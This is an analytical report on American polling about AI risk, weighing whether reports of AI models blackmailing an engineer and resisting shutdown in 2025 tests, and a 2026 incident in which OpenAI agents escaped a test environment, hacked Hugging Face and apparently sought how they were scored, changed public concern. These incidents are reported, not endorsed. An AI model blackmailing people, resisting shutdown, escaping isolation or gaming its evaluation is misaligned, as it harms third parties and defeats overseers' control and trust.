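| Seismic Foundation | June, more than 10,000 in all | Possibly the third |
| Pew Research Center | 9 to 15 June, 5,023 in all | None |
| Toscano and Bailey | 18 June, 763 voters | None |
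| YouGov | 27 to 30 June, 1,112 in all | None |
| University of South Carolina | 15 to 30 July, 1,009 in all | None |
| Imagining the Digital Future | 17 to 20 July, 1,005 in all | None |
| NORC | April, August and November | None |

Seismic does not seem to have published the exact dates of its interviews. The survey took place in June, so it cannot be used to study the first two reports, but it is large enough that the dates are worth requesting.

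Verasight's survey is less useful than it looks. It asked whether people felt optimistic (36%) or pessimistic (34%) about AI's growing role in society, but not about losing control of AI. Only the interviews of 19 June clearly came before publication. If Verasight interviewed 250 people a day, comparing that day's answers with later ones would reliably detect only changes of about 12 points or more.

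### What the two daily surveys show

Nobody seems to have used either daily survey to test the effect of the self-preservation reports. Jones comes closest, by analyzing when opinion turned.

Every day since 18 April 2024, an automated survey that Jones funds personally has asked 11 randomly chosen American users of the survey platform Prolific whether they support further development of AI. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support rose by 0.41 points a year until the spring of 2025 and then fell by 0.98 points a year.

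Jones estimated the turning point with segmented regression, which fits two connected straight lines to the data and finds the best date for the join. That date was 18 April 2025, five weeks before the blackmail story. The standard error is 19 days, so the 95% interval runs from about 12 March to 25 May and just includes the first two reports. The turn probably came before them, but this analysis does not rule out a later date. Jones labels the analysis speculative and does not attribute the turn to any event.

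A story that shocked people should produce a sudden drop, perhaps followed by a recovery, but Jones's second line declines for more than a year, which a single week of news doesn't easily explain. A sudden drop might still be hidden in the daily noise. With 30 days of answers before a story and 30 days after it, the survey would usually detect a drop only if it were at least about 0.36 points, which is more than four months' worth of the later decline.

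The turn was also not apparent at the time. On 20 June, the day of Anthropic's third report, *More Americans Now Call AI ‘Exciting,’ ‘Useful,’ and ‘Futuristic’* (Ticong, 2025) still described growing support for AI, based on Jones's earlier results.

The Civiqs survey has a daily sample eight times as large and includes a more relevant question, whether people trust AI to be safe. Net trust (the percentage who trusted it minus the percentage who did not) fell from −43 to −46 between April and August. Net opinion fell further on broader questions, from −3 to −9 on whether AI is a good or bad thing and from −23 to −31 on its impact on the world.

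If the blackmail and shutdown stories had driven the change, one would expect the opposite, because they should have damaged trust in AI's safety most. That trust may have had less room to fall, since about two thirds of respondents already distrusted AI's safety. The April figures also rest on only five days of interviews, so the size of every change is uncertain. Still, a large and lasting loss of trust in AI's safety looks unlikely.

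Civiqs publishes trend lines smoothed by a statistical model rather than raw daily results. The smoothing would spread a sudden jump on 23 May over the surrounding days and make it look gradual. A proper test for such a jump would need the individual answers.

### A test that someone could still run

The best material comes from Civiqs, which asked people to say in their own words how AI is unsafe. It sorted the 4,565 replies by their main concern. Several categories each match one of the rival events, so the replies could show which story, if any, people had in mind.

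| Main reason for calling AI unsafe | Share of replies | Event that should increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of control and regulation | 12% | Fight over state AI laws |
| Dependence and loss of critical thinking | 11% | MIT study of ChatGPT users |
| Job losses and economic harm | 9% | Warnings from company leaders |
| Deepfakes and impersonation | 8% | Veo 3 |
| AI becoming autonomous | 8% | Self-preservation reports |

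One reply in the last category reads, "AI is already trying to eliminate any limits humans put on it." Whoever wrote it could easily have read the shutdown story, but could also have just watched *The Terminator*, which many replies mention by name. The date of the reply would help distinguish these possibilities.

With dated individual replies from Civiqs, the analysis would go as follows:

1. Compare replies from 26 April to 21 May with those from 26 May to 19 June, after weighting the two groups to match on age, sex, education and party.
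2. Check whether the "autonomous" category grew more than the others, and count words such as "blackmail" and "shut down" separately.
3. Repeat the comparison for trust in AI to be helpful, which the reports should affect less than trust in its safety.
4. Pretend that the story broke on 9 May and compare replies before and after that date. A difference there would suggest a trend that had already begun.
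5. Repeat everything with only 16 to 20 May and 23 to 27 May, which cover the same days of the week and end before Amodei's warning about jobs.

The narrow comparison excludes more of the other news, but it has only about 450 interviews on each side, so it could detect a change in trust only if the change were roughly 11 points or more. The wide comparison could detect a change of about five points. For the "autonomous" category, if the replies are spread evenly over the four months, the wide comparison would usually detect a rise from 8% to 12%. Even a rise of that size would be large if only a minority of people had heard about the tests.

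A British survey from the same days would be useful. The BBC reported the blackmail story on 23 May, but few people in Britain had a reason to follow a vote in Congress on American state laws. If concern about losing control of AI rose in both countries, the House vote would be a poor explanation, though Veo 3 would still be a possible one.

The researcher should publish the plan before looking at the data, and publish the result whatever it is. *Fitting z-curves to estimate the size of the UESD file drawer* (Frese, 2024) examined 1,095 estimates from studies that used this design. Most of the statistically significant findings would probably replicate, but the pattern of results suggests that researchers have left many null findings unpublished. The lack of a published analysis of the blackmail story may therefore mean either that nobody has done one or that somebody found no effect and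 didn't publish it.

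## Who heard of the reports, and what hearing about them does

The blackmail and shutdown stories could only worry people who heard about them, so estimating their effect on national concern requires knowing what share of people heard and how much those people's concern changed on average. No published poll seems to have asked whether people had heard of either test. Several experiments give a rough idea of the change in concern, though the researchers did not design them around these stories.

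### How many people heard

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October, comes closest to measuring awareness of the blackmail story. The pollsters asked when AI would be able to do various things, and one of the possible answers was "already can". Just under half of adults said that AI can already deceive people, and fewer said that it can already act to avoid a shutdown. Pew Research Center asked Americans in June 2025 how much they had heard about AI in general, which doesn't show whether they had heard the blackmail story.

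Many of the people who answered correctly could have done so without having heard of Anthropic or Palisade, since anyone who has seen *The Terminator* might guess the answer. A person who had read about the shutdown test and thought it contrived might have answered "never". There was no earlier poll, so just as many people may have known or guessed the right answer in April.

The poll also found more worry among adults who scored high on knowledge of AI's current abilities, but the scoring itself produces some of that link. Among high scorers, 79% called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. People earned points for saying that AI can already deceive humans and resist shutdown, and someone who suspects the worst of AI would get both right without having read anything. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023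 letter calling for a pause in AI development, published the results.

An October 2025 survey suggests that the shutdown story had not changed many people's basic view of AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that 41.5% of adults at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33% disagreed. Palisade's shutdown test is a fairly direct counterexample to that statement. Again, there is no figure from before the reports, and some who agreed may have meant only that humans build and start these systems.

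Polls on other AI subjects give some idea of how many people hear such news. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) asked voters which companies they had heard of. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) covered the dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the US defense department use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), people recorded spoken reactions to several AI stories, including one about sexualised images of women and children made by xAI's chatbot Grok.

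| Subject | Field dates | Sample | Awareness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can "hallucinate", or make things up | 7–16 October 2025 | 2,519 adults | 46.6% had heard people say so | Eom and colleagues |
| Anthropic's dispute with the defense department | 25 February 2026 | 1,976 adults | 12% had heard a lot, 56% little or nothing | Morning Consult |
| Anthropic | 13–20 March 2026 | 2,187 registered voters | 47% had heard of it | Alvarez and colleagues |
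| The Grok images | 23 March–3 April 2026 | 1,087 adults | 13% volunteered that they had not heard | Slingshot Strategies |

The share who had heard of Anthropic, 47%, is probably well above the figure for May 2025, because by March 2026 the company had been in the news for weeks. Awareness of the blackmail story could still be higher than 47%, because some headlines did not name Anthropic and a reader can remember that an AI threatened an engineer but forget who made it.

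Voters with a postgraduate degree were 26 points more likely to have heard of Anthropic than those with a high school education or less, and Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans. If the blackmail story spread in the same way, any effect on concern should be largest among Democrats with postgraduate degrees, and a pollster with a big enough sample could check that group first.

The dispute with the defense department is a useful comparison because it was a single news story about the same company. On the day of the poll, more than half of adults had heard little or nothing about it. Awareness may have grown later, since the department was still issuing threats when the poll was taken. The Grok figure is a minimum, because nobody asked people directly whether they had heard of the incident. Some of the other respondents may have been reacting to the interviewer's description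 of it.

At a guess, between 10% and 40% of American adults heard about the blackmail test in the weeks after the story broke. The figure for the shutdown test could be quite different.

### Correcting for people who say yes to everything

A direct question would have needed a check, because some people say they have heard of things that don't exist. Alvarez and colleagues put an invented company, Moros, on their list, and 1.8% of voters said they had heard of it. A pollster could do the same with an invented news story and then correct the result:

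true awareness = (yes to the real story − yes to the invented story) ÷ (1 − yes to the invented story)

Suppose that in a hypothetical survey, 30% of people say they have heard of an AI that blackmailed an engineer, and 12% say they have heard of an AI that locked a manager out of her office, a story made up for the survey. True awareness of the blackmail story would be (0.30 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12), or about 20%. This assumes that people who missed the real story are as likely to say they heard it as they are to say they heard the made-up one.

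The correction lowers Anthropic's figure only from 47% to 46%. It would probably matter much more for a news story, because an alarming story about AI sounds familiar even to people who missed it. Respondents to a poll on the subject today could also confuse the 2025 tests with later incidents.

### What reading about AI risk does to concern

The experiments that most resemble a week of news coverage showed people headlines. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Some saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports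 that the catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about current harms.

This suggests that a headline alone can raise the sort of concern that the self-preservation reports might have raised. Hoes and Gilardi's result also makes deepfakes a more reliable comparison item in the YouGov polls. If frightening headlines about extinction had made people less worried about deepfakes, the reports themselves would have lowered the deepfake figure.

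Longer reading can change views. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked Americans for their views on AI before and after they read several pages of text. Of the 815 people in the final sample, 97 read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, including a passage that likened AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Their views shifted substantially across a set of questions that included whether humans might lose control of AI and whether safety testing works.

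Participants in this experiment read far more carefully than most people read the news. They earned $16.50 each and took 38 minutes on average, and Hou and colleagues dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right. The statements about losing control were worded differently before and after the reading, which could explain some of the shift on that subject.

The other 718 people read neutral explanations of AI. One version described the systems in human terms, saying for example that models "think" and "make decisions", while the other avoided such language and used words like "mechanisms". The wording made little or no difference to people's views. This suggests that changing a few verbs in the coverage would not have changed its immediate effect on concern by much, although critics may be right that words like "threatened" and "blackmail" mislead readers about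 what a language model is. The result is weaker evidence about the blackmail story than about an ordinary explainer, because the blackmail story would be hard to tell without human language.

A similar study found no increase in general concern about AI. *What's scaring people about AI?*, an article by Travis M. on the website Clearer Thinking, describes a survey of 403 Americans in October 2025. Participants rated their general concern about AI, read about 16 possible problems with it, and then rated their concern again. One problem was a superintelligence that would try to prevent anyone from stopping it, which is close to the subject of the self-preservation reports.

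A sample of 403 people answering twice would usually reveal an average shift of a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, assuming individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The difference from Hou and colleagues is therefore more likely due to the outcome measured than to sample size. A person who becomes more afraid of superintelligence may not change her answer about AI in general, especially if she was already worried about deepfakes and scams. Before reading anything, 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society. Some may also have repeated their first answer to be consistent, and the study had no control group to show how answers change when people read about something else.

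Both results fit the national polls reasonably well. Pew found no change in June 2025 on its broad question about AI in daily life, while YouGov found a change on its narrower question about extinction.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

Telling people that powerful AI is near seems to have little effect. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Three randomly assigned groups read that experts expected AI to be capable of replacing people in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group received no date. Support for policies such as retraining and a universal basic income was essentially the same in all four groups.

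The results on worry are less clear. UC Merced first says that the nearer dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but later says that only the 2060 date raised worry significantly. Menon and Zhang suggest that a distant forecast may have seemed more credible. If so, a claim can be too alarming to have much effect, and readers may have reacted the same way to a headline about a blackmailing chatbot.

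"Essentially the same" does not rule out an effect of several percentage points. If the four groups were of equal size, each had about 610 people, and a comparison between two of them would usually detect only a difference of about 8 points or more. A person can also become more worried about AI without wanting the government to do anything new about it, so unchanged policy views are weak evidence of unchanged concern.

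### An evening at Harvard

The most detailed figures on changes of mind come from a public event, which exposed people to the arguments far more intensely than a news story would. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard book event where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI would cause human extinction. He spoke for 13 minutes, answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the before and after answers of 89 people in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

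Before the event, these people gave an average probability of 50.5% that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies could proceed largely unimpeded. Afterwards, the average was 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range after the event, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

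| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Chose a higher range | Chose a lower range | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One further person had heard nothing at all about the arguments.)

The audience was very different from the general public. They had chosen to attend an evening event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their typical estimate on arrival was between 40% and 60%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Only about half of the audience completed both surveys, and the second survey would have missed anyone who left early because they found the argument silly. The polling was anonymous, but some people may still have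 raised their estimates because they thought this was expected. The speaker was also one of the two researchers who analysed the results.

The pattern by familiarity could be partly an illusion, because Kestin and Soares asked about earlier familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds might have decided that they had known very little beforehand, which would put them in the "a little" row.

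People who already follow AI are the most likely to come across a story about a safety test, but in this audience they changed their estimates least. If that pattern is real, the 2025 reports probably didn't reach the people whose estimates they might have changed most.

It is also unclear how long such changes last. Kestin and Soares, Hou and colleagues, and Travis M. all measured views in the same session as the talk or the reading. YouGov's June poll began five weeks after the blackmail story.

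### Why a ranking of messages does not measure belief

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which arguments about AI would move people to act, and existential risk came last. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The method, called maximum difference scaling, works like this:

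1. A participant sees four of the 18 messages, chosen at random.
2. She picks the most compelling and the least compelling of the four.
3. She repeats this 15 times, so she sees each message about three times on average.
4. The researchers turn everyone's choices into a score for each message, and average the scores by theme.

Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk scored worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

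Trippenbach and colleagues did not ask people how concerned they were before and after reading, so their results don't show whether stories about AI escaping control worry people. The study used a forced choice between messages, which produces only relative scores. One message would have come first and another last whether all 18 bored readers or terrified them.

People also tend to choose messages they already agree with, and these may have the least room to change opinion. Suppose a message about jobs raises the share of participants concerned about jobs from 70% to 71%, while a message about extinction raises the share concerned about extinction from 40% to 46% (these numbers are invented). Most participants would probably still call the jobs message more compelling, because more of them worry about jobs, even though the extinction message changed six times as many minds.

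Each theme had only three messages, so a single message could also change a theme's average a lot. The mental health theme did badly mainly because of one message, a first-person anecdote about an AI therapist. Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero, the middle of the scale. The test was meant to help campaigners get petition signatures, and the ranking may well be useful for that. For the self-preservation reports, the ranking is better evidence of how much priority people give the issue than of how concerned they are about it.

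### Warnings compared with incidents

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the score is low because extinction is abstract, whereas people respond to concrete events they can picture. If so, a story about a particular AI that threatened a particular engineer could do better than a general warning. Focus groups in the summer of 2026 tried something similar.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on tests with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to a script to show how they felt about it from moment to moment. On 28 and 29 July, participants heard an argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives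 did not.

For the groups on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risk now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals. Several people brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, though the new script itself mentioned science fiction.

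That mention is one of several reasons to treat the result as an idea for an experiment more than as a finding. Engagious also swapped an argument that AI makes people dumber for one that it dehumanises them, which scored much better. A better script overall could have made people more receptive to every part of it. Focus groups are also small, the summary gives neither the number of participants nor any dial scores, and nobody randomly assigned people to hear one script or the other.

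Even if it holds, it may not carry over to the 2025 reports. The Hugging Face intrusion happened to a real company, whereas the engineer in the blackmail test, his affair and his employer were all fictional. A sceptical listener who learns this could reasonably treat the story as another warning. Someone who hears it second-hand, without the word "fictional", might take it for a real incident. The people who read the least of the article may therefore have been the most alarmed.

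Concrete details do not always increase worry, either. People in Slingshot Strategies' survey were sceptical about AI in war when asked about it in general. When they heard that the US military had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, the most common response was support.

### Reach multiplied by effect

The earlier example assumed that a fifth of the public heard the blackmail story and that their concern rose by 10 points, which raised national concern by 2 points. Both inputs were invented, so the table shows how the national rise, in percentage points, changes with them.

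| Share who heard | Effect of 3 points | Effect of 10 points | Effect of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 1 | 2 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2 | 4 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 4 | 8 |

YouGov's pair of polls from March and June 2025 would usually detect a change in concern about extinction only if it were about 8 points or more. In the table, only the widest reach combined with the largest effect produces a change that large. Pew's larger surveys would usually detect a change of about 3 points, which three of the nine combinations exceed. But Pew asked about AI in daily life, and a story about blackmail would probably affect answers to that question less than it would affect concern about extinction.

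The 2-point figure may also be too high, for two reasons. Effects fade, and if half of this one had gone by the time YouGov polled at the end of June, only 1 point would have remained. The people who heard may also have been mostly those who already followed AI closely, whose concern would rise less. Suppose they made up 15% of the public, the other 5% who heard did not follow AI closely, and concern rose by 3 points in the first group and 12 in the second, as at the Harvard event. The national rise would then be 0.15 × 3 + 0.05 × 12, or about 1 point, before any fading.

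The calculation also works backwards. Concern about extinction rose by 6 points in YouGov's polls. For the reports to have caused all of it, the effect on the people who heard would have had to be this large:

- 60 points if 10% heard
- 30 points if 20% heard
- 15 points if 40% heard

At the Harvard event, an hour of argument raised the share of people who put the risk at 40% or higher by 8 points, from 57% to 65%. That audience started out unusually worried, so it had fewer people left to persuade than the public, and it answered a different question. Still, it seems unlikely that a news story had nearly four times that effect on a fifth of the country. The reports could have caused the whole 6-point rise only if far more people heard about them than the awareness polls suggest, or if the story frightened people much more than the hour-long event with Soares did.

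The reports could easily have caused part of the rise. The true rise may have been as small as half a point, which a 2.5-point effect on a fifth of the public would produce. To detect a 2-point rise reliably, YouGov would have needed about 17,000 people in each poll, roughly fifteen times as many as it had.

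## How the 2025 reports compare with other large AI news events

The self-preservation reports probably had an effect so small that polls could easily have missed it. The effects of two bigger news events should be easier to detect. In 2023, ChatGPT spread around the world, and researchers and executives signed two public warnings about AI. In 2026, AI agents broke into a real company's systems, and heads of leading AI companies then called for a slowdown.

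### The warnings of 2023

In the first warning, an open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In the second, a one-sentence statement, the Center for AI Safety ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed that statement.

| Date | Event | Poll result |
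|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | – |
| Mid-December 2022 | – | Pew: 38% more concerned than excited |
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter | – |
| 3 April 2023 | – | YouGov: 46% concerned about extinction |
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | – |
| Early August 2023 | – | Pew: 52% more concerned than excited |
| 20 November 2023 | – | YouGov: 43% concerned about extinction |

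Pew's measure of general concern rose by 14 points in under eight months, far more than chance could explain. But the cause is no easier to identify than in 2025, because ChatGPT was about two weeks old at the first survey, and its growth, the release of GPT-4, the letter and the statement all came before the second.

General concern has stayed between 50% and 52% in the three years since the shift. A letter that was in the news for a few weeks explains such a lasting change poorly, and a product that people keep encountering at work and at school explains it better. Concern about extinction, by contrast, gradually fell to 36% by the end of 2024, as one would expect if the warnings had caused a temporary scare.

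But nobody seems to know how concerned people were about extinction before the letter. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about it 12 days after the letter came out. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, asked 2,444 adults similar questions on 14 April, also after the letter. Pollsters tend to write questions about an event once it is news, so the most relevant questions often have no baseline from before the event.

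Polls did measure concern both before and after the extinction statement. Concern fell by three points between April and the November poll by YouGov (2023), with a margin of error of about three points if the design effects were similar to those of 2025. The statement set off the highest peak in searches for "AI extinction" of the next two years, but six months later people were no more worried than before it. Concern may have been higher in June, but YouGov has no reading from that month. A spike in searches for the blackmail story would therefore not, by itself, be evidence of lasting concern.

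### The break-in and the polls that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that their main aim was apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

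The warnings came about two months later. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and that Dario Amodei then published an essay urging the top US companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it, but President Trump opposed a slowdown, citing competition with China.

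Four polls came out within about a month of the essay. Landymore and *Anket*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, describe one by the news outlet Politico. CBS News reports its own poll in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders (2026) cover a survey by the Associated Press and NORC in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Quinnipiac University released the fourth.

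| Poll | Timing | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, over 2,000 adults | Fielded in September, published on the 16th | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About a third "moderate", 20% "seriously high", 17% "almost certain" |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most are worried |
| AP-NORC, 2,140 adults | Fielded 24–28 September | The speed of AI's development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
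| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

These results show that the public is worried, but not that the worry is new. The "now" in Landymore's headline implies a change, but Politico's question measures only how worried people were at one time. Politico published four days after news of Amodei's essay, so some or all of its interviews may have taken place before the essay.

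Question wording matters as much here as it did in 2025. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough and that development should pause. When Quinnipiac University also offered a slowdown as an option, 30% chose to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety and 47% chose to slow down. In YouGov's first poll of April 2023, 69% had supported a pause, but the proposed pause covered only some kinds of AI development for six months, and the question mentioned the leaders who had signed the letter. Because the questions differed, these results don't show that support for a pause fell from 69% to 48% and then, in two weeks, to 30%.

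In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. Someone who fears that a terrorist will use AI to design a virus can truthfully say that AI threatens human survival, so the 73% who were very or somewhat concerned are not all afraid of AI that escapes human control. Still, a third of the public is a large share to be more worried about agents, though without an earlier reading there is no way to tell whether the break-in raised it.

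### The question that Quinnipiac repeated

Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The first poll came before the self-preservation reports, and the third after both the break-in and the leaders' warnings.

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
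| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

Quinnipiac University described the September result as little changed. It had interviewed 1,397 adults in March, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the margin on the change is 4.7 points. The measured two-point fall is therefore compatible with a true change anywhere from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three. A large rise in general pessimism after the break-in looks very unlikely.

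Surprisingly, pessimism had risen 11 points over the previous year, when nothing like the break-in had happened. Some of that rise came from undecided people forming an opinion. Among those who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose eight points, from 54% to 62%, and was 61% in September.

The flat result is weaker evidence about fear of losing control of AI, because the question, like Pew's, covers only daily life. A person can be horrified that hundreds of agents attacked a company and still expect AI to help with her shopping lists and tax forms. Good news may also have offset some of the bad, since CBS News found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI.

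Events may also take time to have an effect. In the Engagious focus groups of mid-August, most participants had not heard of the break-in. If the wider public was similar, many people first heard of it through the leaders' essay, and Quinnipiac published its poll only 18 days after news of the essay.

### Whether 73% is high

International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) put the 73% in its headline. There seems to be no earlier figure to compare it with. Quinnipiac's March release reports no question about survival, so its finding that 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI is not comparable with the 73%.

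Other pollsters had already found figures this high with similar questions. In December 2025, seven months before the break-in, 77% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's news item from August 2023, reports that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. All three questions ask only what AI "could" do, so even people who worry very little can agree.

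These comparisons show that a figure of 73% can occur without a recent scare, but they aren't good enough to show that concern stayed level.

A comparison that suggests the opposite is just as weak. In The Argument's poll of early June 2026, described by Jain, 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely. In September, 37% of adults in Politico's poll called the chance that AI would destroy humanity "seriously high" or "almost certain". The polls covered different groups, and destroying humanity is not quite the same as extinction, although the ten-point rise is large and its timing fits a reaction to the break-in. In the Yahoo poll of October 2025, 53% said AI would destroy humanity, and comparing Politico's figure with that one gives a 16-point fall.

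### Questions asked before and after July 2026

YouGov's question about the end of the human race is the best match because YouGov asked it in the spring of 2026 and again in September. According to YouGov's article on the September results, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

If liberals make up a little over a quarter of adults, a 19-point rise among them would raise the national figure by roughly five points. If moderates were still at their 2023 level, that would put national concern at around 48% to 51%, compared with 45% in spring 2026. Polls of YouGov's usual size cannot reliably detect a rise of three to six points, and moderates could have moved in either direction.

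Party politics is a serious alternative explanation for the rise in concern among liberals. The break-in should have worried conservatives too, and in August 2023 Democrats and Republicans answered almost identically when asked about AI as a threat to the human race. By September 2026, three quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Some of the rise among liberals may come from distrust of a president who opposes a slowdown. Some of it may also have happened before July, since the comparison with 2023 spans three years.

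YouGov reported rising worry about AI in two other articles. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* covers the United States, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings. A rise in both countries would be harder to attribute to American party politics, and would be some evidence that the warnings, or the break-in behind them, caused it.

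The question about speed is much less useful because a different pollster asked it each time. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a January Fox News poll in which 59% thought AI was moving too quickly. YouGov (2026) got 63% from 1,559 adult citizens on 25–27 July, seven weeks before the essay, and AP-NORC got 64% in late September. About 11% of YouGov's respondents chose none of the three speeds, while almost all of AP-NORC's chose one. Among people who chose a speed, the figures are 60%, 71% and 65%. These fall after July, while the full-sample figures rise slightly, so even the direction of the change is uncertain.

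A panel would avoid many of these problems. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on one, in which 1,241 adults answered in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The second round ended on 19 July, so it is most useful as a baseline for what followed. The share of all respondents expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change well within the margin of error.

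In the same panel, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% in four months, and it rose just as much among the people Annenberg interviewed twice. So American views on AI can change quickly, at least on a matter that affects electricity bills and local land, although answers to the general question did not reflect this change.

### The cases side by side

The table includes the self-preservation reports for comparison. The break-in and the slowdown calls count as one case because no published poll separates them.

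| | ChatGPT's spread, 2022–23 | Pause letter and extinction statement, 2023 | Self-preservation reports, 2025 | Break-in and slowdown calls, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test or real incident** | Neither; a product launch | Neither; warnings | Tests with fictional victims or simple maths problems | A test that harmed a real company, then warnings |
| **Measures that moved** | Pew's general concern, up 14 points | Searches for "AI extinction"; YouGov's extinction concern was no higher by November | YouGov's extinction concern, up 6 points | YouGov reported rising worry; Quinnipiac's harm question stayed flat |
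| **Repeated question available** | Yes, from Pew | For the statement, but not for the letter | Yes, from YouGov and Pew | Yes, from YouGov and Quinnipiac |
| **Rival explanations** | GPT-4, the letter and the statement | ChatGPT's continued growth | Veo 3, *AI 2027*, general unease about AI | Party politics, the midterm campaign, data centres |

ChatGPT is the only case with a large, lasting and well-measured change, and it was not a safety story. In the other three, the change was smaller, it faded, or the evidence for it is contradictory. A larger event therefore makes a reaction easier to detect but not easier to explain. It may even make the reaction harder to explain, because large events generate other news. The break-in led to warnings, which prompted a presidential response, which in turn led to a party dispute, all before most pollsters had started their interviews.

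### Did the 2025 reports prepare the ground?

Reading about AI that resisted shutdown in the 2025 demonstrations may have made people readier to believe later warnings. The timing fits, since most of the rise in Quinnipiac's harm figure came between April 2025 and March 2026, after the first reports and before the break-in. Over roughly the same year, YouGov found a ten-point rise in strong concern about the decline of human oversight. When company leaders issued their warnings in September, only 26% of Politico's respondents dismissed them as a marketing stunt, even though 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in those leaders.

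But concern rose by similar amounts on Quinnipiac's other questions over that year. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education went from 54% to 64%, and the share of workers worried that AI would make their own jobs obsolete went from 21% to 30%. The blackmail reports had nothing to do with education. As with YouGov's comparison items in June 2025, a general decline in opinion of AI explains most of the pattern, even without the reports. People may also believe a warning from a source they distrust because it seems to go against the source's own interests, regardless of what they have read before.

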